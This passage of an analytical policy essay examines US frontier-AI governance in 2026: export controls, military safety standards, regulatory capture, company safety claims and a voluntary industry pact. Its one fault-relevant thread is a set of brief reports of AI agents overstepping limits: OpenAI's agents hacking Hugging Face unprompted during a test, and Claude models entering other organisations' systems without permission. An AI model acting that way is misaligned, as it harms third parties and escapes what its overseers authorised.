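The government has three good arguments for wide discretion. First, if a model's safeguards have failed, attackers can exploit it within hours, while a hearing takes weeks. Second, publishing proof of the failure could teach people how to repeat it. Third, armed forces that depend on a supplier need to know that its product will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, emphasises the uncertainty when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who learns during a mission that the software won't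 perform a task has no time to find another supplier.

A need to act quickly justifies a short order better than an open-ended one. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice", and the Pentagon's designation had no end date. The Pentagon also gave itself about six months to stop using Claude. That may have been as fast as it could safely replace the model, but it could have heard Anthropic's side in that time. Secrecy can be a reason to keep a bypass from the public, but not from the company that has to fix it or from a judge who can read the evidence in private. Dependence is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but not for making a company that supplies army boots stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement would have required.

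The Cato Institute objects that the executive can now take a model off the market "on a whim". It argues that no specific statute binds the government in these decisions, no published threshold defines when a model is too dangerous, and companies cannot appeal. A president could therefore punish an AI company for being "too woke" and call it a matter of security. Michael, who is now also vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government will probably use export controls again if a company doesn't "cooperate".

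Parts of this objection go too far. Lutnick did cite statutes, and one of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the controls. Anthropic fought its designation in two courts and won in one of them. But Cato is right that there was no published threshold, and the laws give little guidance on what would make an AI model too dangerous to export. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the law that ordinarily lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to win just by showing that they misjudged the evidence.

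Michael's remark also makes it hard to call the government's agreements with developers voluntary. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may hand over a model for testing because it fears a similar letter. This could improve safety if the tests are good, but the company's agreement is then poor evidence that it considers the tests reasonable.

Officials could keep the ability to act fast and still accept limits. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest the Commerce Department could publish a control listing the technical features of the models it worries about, so that every developer would know whether its models are covered. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act's temporary emergency orders would come close to this.

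### Race claims and military safety standards

Security arguments can also affect how carefully a government tests the systems it buys. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that claims about an AI race with China are weakening the engineering standards that make military systems safe.

These standards grew partly out of work on nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought that experts should estimate a technology's risks and that society should decide how much risk to tolerate. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once there is a limit, engineers have to show that a particular system stays within it in a particular use. On one common four-level scale, a level 3 safety function may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. A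 function that failed 2% of the time would reach only level 1, the lowest.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of this tradition without its content. A traditional "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific environment. Developers use the term for arguments that a general-purpose model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. They also rely on general tests of a model's capabilities. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, because a test of vehicles in general would mean very little.

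Khlaaf and Myers West argue that claims of an AI race make these substitutes look good enough by treating rapid adoption as a measure of national strength. They expect that if the military fills its systems with poorly tested models, adversaries will exploit the flaws and the country will lose the advantage it was racing to protect.

They show that developers and politicians have invoked an AI race and that the developers' methods differ from traditional ones. But they don't identify a military programme that lowered a specific safety requirement because of the race. Their best example is a Pentagon task force on generative AI, which ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is better evidence for their argument, because in it Hegseth judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.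 Their doubts about what AI can do are now less convincing. They wrote that the networks behind these models can't solve tasks outside their training data, but Mythos has since reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human experts had missed for decades.

A defender of faster adoption can reply that people also die when adoption is delayed. Starr's method weighs risks against benefits, so a real threat from a rival could justify tolerating more risk, as wartime armies often do. The model would then be compared with what soldiers would otherwise use. If tired analysts pick the wrong target 5% of the time and a model does so 1% of the time, requiring an error rate of 0.1% before anyone uses the model could lead to more deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. That is a reason for caution, since a thousand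 copies of one model may all make the same mistake, unlike a thousand analysts, but the comparison with humans is still relevant. The reply is a persuasive case for a looser limit in wartime, but someone still has to set that limit and test the model against it in the conditions where soldiers will use it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly fits the account that Khlaaf and Myers West gave in 2025. They mostly blamed developers for lowering standards, but here Anthropic restricted its model's use in autonomous weapons, saying it wasn't reliable enough, and the Pentagon wanted the restriction removed. Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control military decisions is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's own complaint that technologists are deciding how many deaths are acceptable. But they wouldn't leave that decision to a defence secretary either,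 and want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the limits after public debate.

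## Company interests in claims of danger and claims of safety

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so governments have to rely partly on what they say. But they also gain or lose money from the policies that follow. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it lost its defence business as a result. A few months later it said that the gap in Fable's safeguards was minor, which would have put its best products back on sale if officials had believed it.

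### Regulation as something companies buy

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it and shapes it for its own benefit. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply in exchange for votes and money, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct problems such as pollution and monopoly. An industry might want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for its product, or fixed prices. Stigler pointed out that the US airline regulator had not approved a single new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

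Companies tend to win contests over regulation because each has more at stake than any one member of the public. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to the price of an AI subscription for 100 million people, and the money is split equally among four companies. Each company gains $50 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbyists, while each subscriber loses too little to bother fighting the rule. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves an industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense.

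The economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory in 1976, arguing that politicians also lose votes when they anger consumers, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants. His version seems to fit AI better, because many voters are worried about the technology and the largest companies often want different laws.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, explained in 1983 how a moral cause can help a business. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because the closures removed legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers could support those politicians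 quietly without ever meeting the Baptists.

In Bruce Yandle's example, Baptists and bootleggers both wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays. Only the bootleggers also wanted officials to ignore illegal sales. In AI policy, safety campaigners might be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. The comparison is most useful for examining the details of a rule. To find out whether profit shaped an AI law, one can look for clauses that help large companies and that a sincere campaigner would have no reason to request.

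Suppose an audit rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a rival with $60 million has to close. If the large company earns an extra $30 million in profit from the rival's customers, it ends up $10 million ahead. Now suppose legislators exempt every company with less than $500 million in revenue. The rival stays open, and the large company pays $20 million and gains nothing. Self-interest could explain a large company's support for the first rule, but not for the second.

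### What each kind of claim can earn

A company can profit from calling its own model dangerous. If a model can find security flaws in a bank's software, the bank may want to buy it, so a warning about the model can also advertise it. A warning can also lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose dangers as well. John Coffee, an expert on securities law, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that a company's disclosures, once regulators have signed off on them, limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Its lawyers will therefore want to list the dangers whatever its managers believe.

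Safety assurances reassure customers, and they also give legislators a reason to leave the matter to the company.

Claims about an AI race with China can help companies win subsidies and legal exemptions. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the race unless its companies could keep training models on copyrighted work. That October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and pointed out that China was adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States. American taxpayers and authors would have borne the cost of granting these requests.

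A company can say without contradiction that AI is dangerous, that it handles the danger well, and that a less careful rival will win if the company has to stop. This is roughly Amodei's position. It might be true, but it is also the combination of claims that would earn a company the most money.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off training its next model. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* reports that the company had sought a valuation of roughly $2 trillion, and at that valuation the gain would be about $140 billion. Critics who think AI companies' warnings of danger are advertising could cite this as a strong example.

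Investors may have had other reasons to buy, though. They may have concluded that a company able to wait six weeks had little to fear from its competitors, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. One morning's trading isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that Amodei expected the rise.

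In September, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had predicted the opposite reaction, that investors would demand a substantial discount if the safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. Companies that advertise danger also risk lawsuits and strict laws.

Delaying a model is better evidence than a speech that a company believes its own claims of danger, if the company loses something by the delay. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But earlier that month its finance chief, Sarah Friar,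 had said that slower releases would not undermine revenue growth. If she was right, withholding the model lost OpenAI little revenue.

The postponed share offerings are weaker evidence and reveal little about how dangerous the companies think AI is. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because "everything happening with safety" made it a bad time. But the company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic moved its offering from October to November because its advisers wanted to show investors the third-quarter results, and a source said they had chosen the new date before the public argument about safety began.

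If Anthropic meant its warnings to win over safety campaigners, they had limited success. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Marketing may well affect the tone and timing of some warnings, but it is a poor explanation for why a company would ask for a law that lets officials block its products.

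### The charge of capture

Capture theory can explain why a company would ask for regulation, if the law would hurt its rivals more. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that companies could discuss safety and slow down together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that companies wanting both new regulations and a waiver were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

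The waiver deserves some suspicion because rivals that agree to release new products less often can each spend less on research without losing customers to the others, as in a cartel. Several experts also doubted that the companies needed it, because US competition authorities had already said that companies may share cybersecurity information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But agreeing on a pace of development is different from sharing information about an attack, and a careful lawyer might want permission before making such an agreement.

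Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with them, but his point about who writes the rules is still reasonable.

The frontier AI laws passed so far don't look much like the work of companies seeking to profit from regulation. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 fall only on the largest companies, and Anthropic endorsed it before the governor signed it. The compulsory wait that Amodei wants would give exempt and foreign competitors time to catch up, which makes it an unusual request for a dominant company.

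Mid-sized developers have more reason to worry. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of some companies that have far less revenue than Google but might pay almost as much for each audit.

Companies can also want federal rules for the ordinary business reason that they need to know what the rules are. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Altman met congressional leaders the same week. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days later. After that, even a company with no wish to harm its rivals would prefer a clear statute.

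Unpublished rules may protect large companies better than strict ones do, because a start-up can't comply with or argue against a rule that only its competitors have seen. In early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to a meeting to clear up confusion about frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

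### Lobbying and election spending

*Anti-Regulatory AI* cites a count in which the number of companies lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Their requests since then have often been specific. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to the governor suggesting that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with the federal testing centre or joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This would have spared developers duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement replace a state duty.

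The AI industry has funded both sides of the regulation debate in elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund that favours light national rules and had more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

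The money going to Leading the Future fits the simplest prediction, that companies and investors oppose rules that would cost them money. Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret, because it could have come from sincere concern about safety or from an expectation of profiting from regulation. These opposing donations count against the idea that the AI industry has one interest and is buying one policy. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of funding regulation for profit should also suspect Leading the Future's donors of funding deregulation for profit.

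### What a motive does to a claim

A company's motive for claiming that AI is dangerous or safe doesn't make the claim false. The claim should still be checked, and once someone has done so, the company's motive no longer matters. For example, METR independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so people don't have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents did.

The motive matters when nobody can check. A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false:

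odds after the statement = odds before × *P*(statement if true) / *P*(statement if false)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. A company with nothing to gain would warn you 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by 9, which raises your estimate to about 69%. A company that profits from looking powerful might also warn you 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, but 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises your estimate to about 27%.

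Most safety assurances are weak evidence without outside checks, since nearly every company will call its product safe. Admissions that could hurt the company are much more credible. For example, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company is unlikely to invent such incidents, because reporting them invites lawsuits and investigations. A warning that AI in general may be dangerous exposes the company to much less risk, so it deserves less weight.

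A company's interest in a claim should also make people look more closely at the remedy it proposes, because the company may describe a danger accurately and then recommend a solution that only it can afford.

### Technology that steers the law

Companies can also influence the law through what they build. In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu studied file-sharing programs, whose designers had tried to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it. Avoidance reduces the burden a law is likely to place on someone, for instance by making violations harder to detect. Change alters the law or its penalties, and Wu thought it happened mainly through lobbying.

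Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge apply this distinction to AI in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. One of their examples of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard matched encrypted records to find out whether people who saw an ad later bought the product in a shop. If encrypted records don't count as personal data, privacy law may not apply, even though Google still learns what it wanted to know. Companies can make similar arguments about synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real people's data.

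Yew and Judge go further than Wu and argue that technology can also help to change the law. Their best example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous and promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies say that the science of testing is too young to support them.

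These positions aren't quite contradictory. A test can catch some dangers and still be too crude to justify writing a pass mark into law, where it might stay for years. But a company can't reasonably tell the public that its tests provide strong evidence of safety while telling legislators that nobody knows how to test. Yew and Judge also worry that government testers lend credibility to the voluntary system. Britain's testing institute often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether companies acted on them.

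Companies can also benefit from exemptions for open models. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important for innovation. The final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. This exemption gives companies a reason to use the word "open" loosely. Meta described its Llama models as open, although critics disputed that they qualified.

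The third route is alignment. In some methods, one AI system judges another's answers with little human involvement. Yew and Judge argue that this hides the workers who prepare the data and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. They note that a European Parliament document used the word "compliance" for a model that follows its developer's own written principles, which is not the same as obeying the law.

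Yew and Judge show how companies could use these technologies to influence the law, but don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people. They also show that companies have made the relevant arguments, but have less evidence that the arguments changed legislators' minds. The open-source exemption is the strongest evidence, but many people outside Google wanted it too. Voluntary practices can also lead to binding ones. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and then required large developers to publish them.

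### How three companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company and reviewed them for relevance. They finished the collection in July 2025. It contained 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

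They used critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how language makes some people's power seem natural. Two of the researchers developed labels for what the documents discussed and how, and tested them on small samples. One of the two then labelled the whole collection, and the team looked for patterns, including what the documents left out.

De and colleagues found that the companies divided responsibility among themselves, governments and users, but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm. The companies welcomed regulation if it was light. Anthropic wanted it to be "surgical", and Google preferred self-regulation in most cases, though it accepted that leaving some decisions to companies would be undemocratic. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with its effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

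OpenAI's argument is a form of technocratic legitimation, in which building the most powerful models qualifies a company to decide how society should handle them. Developers do learn things from building models that outsiders can't easily learn, but those things don't include how much risk the public should accept.

The study has limits. It searched for documents using the terms "responsibility" and "accountability", so the prominence of those themes isn't surprising. Another team might have labelled the documents differently, and the study didn't compare AI companies with companies in other industries, such as drug companies. Some of the material was old, including a page that describes GPT-4 as OpenAI's latest model, and Anthropic has since asked for much more regulation than the documents suggest. The finding about accountability seems more robust, because anyone can check the quoted passages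 for a sentence that identifies who pays.

De and colleagues also found that Anthropic compared AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to test flights of new aircraft. Governments strictly regulate both industries, so these are strange comparisons for anyone who wants to avoid regulation.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology leaders signed a short agreement at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI. The others were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control for each company:

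1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and oversees repairs.

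The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law later, but the accord creates no legal duties, deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

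Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The article's author, who worked on binding security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. This criticism is mostly right, although the pact ends by stating that the companies are "committed to doing this".

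An AI safety pledge may matter legally because the FTC can punish companies for deceiving the public. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, explains that a company may be acting deceptively if it makes a public commitment and doesn't keep it. But the FTC would need a promise that it could compare with the company's conduct. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* point out that the pledge doesn't define "robust internal controls" or "alignment". The FTC could easily tell whether a company had kept a promise to let a named auditor in by March.

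The day after the signing, news came out that the FTC was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation had been under way for weeks, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage*, so it wasn't an attempt to enforce the agreement.

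AI Central argues that the agreement is regulatory capture, because the signatories already have all four layers and, if Congress turned them into law, only competitors would have to pay for new ones. This could happen, particularly to developers of open models, who can't monitor a model once other people run it on their own computers. But Meta has released open models too, and Congress could exempt small companies, as California did. For now the agreement doesn't burden the signatories' rivals, so capture explains it less well than the theory that safety promises help to avert binding law.

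The signatories did not necessarily all want to avert a law. Amodei had called for binding rules that month and did so again in November. At the White House he said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump opposed strict regulation, and a company that wants a law may still sign the only agreement available.

### Whether companies can regulate themselves

The best argument for self-regulation is that companies can change their own rules as quickly as their models change, while Congress may take years. Companies also have some reason to behave well. Mehta says they need customers to trust AI, and that many of their employees are genuinely worried by models the public hasn't seen. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the agreement as a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves important questions open.

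Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that the government doesn't let drug companies approve their own drugs or Boeing certify its own planes. Many of the AI companies in Trump's pact made similar promises to Biden in July 2023, and their safeguards still failed in the summer of 2026. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 promises, told Sanger that officials knew at the time that the promises would not be enough. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get.

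Sanger thinks the new agreement improves on the old one because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The third layer calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but it doesn't clearly require embedding one. That person might visit once a year and see only what the company chooses to show.

Other industries suggest when self-regulation works. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and rates every plant, and many experts credit it with making the plants safer. Its members knew that another accident anywhere could shut them all down, and a government regulator could punish a plant that ignored the institute's advice. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did worse. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had improved their environmental record more slowly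 than other chemical companies. At that time the programme had no outside checks or real penalties.

Like the nuclear operators, AI companies would probably all face strict laws after a disaster at one of them. The agreement also promises outside checks, which Responsible Care lacked. But it doesn't specify any consequence for a company that fails them, and no federal regulator with the power to stop a release enforces it. The auditors don't have to publish their findings, so the public may not learn that a company has failed.

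## How well the theories explain US policy in 2026

Company interests, appeals to expertise, appeals to national survival, and officials' response to evidence are four possible explanations of why the US government acts on some claims about AI and ignores others. It changed course on frontier AI several times between April and October 2026, so the explanations can be compared on the same events.

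### What each explanation predicts

Anyone who writes predictions in December 2026 already knows what happened and can easily fit the predictions to it. Deriving them from theories published long before, and stating what would count against each one, helps prevent this.

If technocratic legitimation is at work, officials will publicly cite tests, studies or scientists to justify decisions that depend little on what the experts find. The theory fails if a leader defends a decision without mentioning experts, or if officials give up a rule they wanted because of a test result.

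Securitisation theory predicts that a leader will describe a threat to the country's survival, an audience will accept that description, and the government will then take measures that normal politics wouldn't allow. Voluntary or routine measures count against the theory.

Stigler's version of interest theory predicts that rules will follow the wishes of the best-organised companies. Peltzman added that politicians also fear angry voters. This is more realistic but harder to test, because almost any outcome is a victory for either companies or voters. A fair test requires predicting beforehand which side will win on which issues. If the theory is right, companies should win on details few people notice, such as the number of days in a testing agreement, and lose on costs voters can see, such as higher electricity bills.

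According to the evidence view, officials act when they learn that a model is dangerous. If this is right, policy should change soon after new evidence appears, address the danger that the evidence concerns, and change more when the evidence is stronger. A policy that changes without new evidence counts against this view, as does one that stays the same after a serious incident.

More than one explanation can be true of the same decision, since an official might act on evidence and then quote experts to win support.

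### From Mythos to the June order

In March 2026 the White House was asking Congress to override state AI laws and not to create a new regulator. On 7 April Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it would share it only with selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk the month before. The accounting firm EY reports that on 5 May the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access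 to new models.

These weeks fit the evidence view well, because officials reacted within days to the danger Anthropic had described. But the officials relied heavily on the company's own account. When GZERO Media published its article, about a month after the March framework, even the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no access to Mythos. The article also suggests that the White House may have become friendlier to Amodei because it wanted the model.

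The White House then drafted an order on testing frontier models and invited AI executives to a signing on 21 May. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pressed the president overnight to drop it. Lennett notes that Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026). Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

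On 29 May, the lawyer Lee (2026) concluded in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that the administration's permissive attitude had outweighed the evidence and that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold". On 2 June, Trump privately signed an order very similar to the one Lee had discussed. Lee was still right that the evidence had not led to anything binding.

The signed order kept most of the draft:

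| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Benchmark for hacking ability | Classified | Classified |
| Who decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | NSA director | NSA director |
| Compulsory licensing | Expressly not authorised | Expressly not authorised |
| Whom the agencies consult at the Commerce Department | Head of its standards institute | Commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |

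(The NSA is the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own.)

Interest theory would predict the main change. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so they got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut. But they didn't get rid of the order. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vice President Vance's counsel, thinks Sacks won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) similarly finds that the core of the draft survived, and calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had mostly deregulated.

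Competition with China, as well as lobbying, could explain the shorter period. GZERO Media cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese language models were about seven months behind American ones. A 90-day wait is more than two-fifths of that lead, while a 30-day wait is about a seventh. Someone who worried about both hackers and China might therefore prefer 30 days without any prompting from a company. This argument probably exaggerates how much waiting would reduce the lead, since a developer can go on training its next model while officials examine the current one. Sacks has long argued that regulation would hold back American firms against China, so it's hard to separate the influence of the lobbying from that of the race claim.

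The evidence view explains why the order exists. Trump signed it eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and its text on the White House website makes "advanced cyber capabilities" the test for covered models. The test doesn't cover a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, older worries that Mythos had done little to change.

Technocratic legitimation explains the order less well than one might expect. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises "the right balance between innovation and national security" and contrasts Trump with Biden, but it doesn't cite a test result, a study or a scientist. The order does give specialists some power, because the NSA director decides which models it covers, but the White House didn't use this to persuade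 the public. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that at least part of the evaluation will happen out of public view. An official could still cite the secret results later to defend a decision about a particular model.

Securitisation theory doesn't explain the order well either. The text mentions "new national security considerations" but doesn't claim a threat to survival, and it asks companies to cooperate voluntarily. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't address what happens to companies that decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models, which gave developers some reason to doubt that they could safely refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already written of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", while Senator Bernie Sanders complained that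 the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both criticisms could be right if officials put heavy pressure on companies but test their models poorly.

### The July break-in and the "hoax" posts

Mythos showed how well a model could hack if asked. The attack on Hugging Face in July, during OpenAI's test of its agents, showed that agents might also hack a company nobody had told them to attack.

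The June order was poorly suited to this danger. Its benchmark might well have identified OpenAI's agents as skilled hackers, but it doesn't measure whether a model stays within its instructions. Officials who followed the evidence would have wanted to add a test for that, or at least to require companies to report when a model exceeds its instructions.

Some members of Congress did move in that direction. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that by mid-September the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against the worst risks. The incident can't have prompted all such efforts, since Obernolte and Trahan had published most of their safety rules in June.

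On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for companies to work together on pacing AI development. President Trump took the opposite position on Monday 14 September, writing that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's appeal to his own strength and intelligence looks much more like charismatic legitimation than technocratic legitimation, because Weber tied charisma to a leader's extraordinary personal gifts. Being "smart" is different from having technical expertise, since a person can have a high IQ without knowing how an AI agent behaves. Trump also appealed to legal authority, another of Weber's grounds for obedience, when he wrote in the same posts that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

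Charisma in Weber's sense also needs followers who recognise it. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of people preferred stricter AI guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Most Americans, it seems, didn't think a strong president was a sufficient safeguard. Trump's most loyal supporters may have thought he was, but the overall figure can't show that.

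The posts also contain an unusual securitising move. Trump denied that AI threatens survival and presented criticism of AI as the threat. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. He wanted to protect the American lead. The move doesn't seem to have led to exceptional measures, since the main result that month was a voluntary accord with the companies.

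Interest theory does not easily explain why the president refused a request from the heads of three leading AI companies in September. Saying that investors and companies opposed to regulation had more influence over him adjusts the theory to fit the result. Even a single company's interests are unclear. Musk reportedly helped to stop the May draft, then joined the calls for pacing less than four months later.

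Sacks used a version of interest theory himself. In October 2025 he called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Lee recalls. In September 2026 he told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", arguing that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits. His argument is reasonable, but the risk of lawsuits gives companies a motive to be careful whether or not the danger is large.

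If a smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, the testing in Trump's own June order is unnecessary, and no finding about the tests had appeared that would explain such a change of mind. A defender of the evidence view might say that Trump dismissed only the idea of AI taking over and that the July attack did little damage, but neither point explains why the tests would no longer be needed.

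### A new name and a task force

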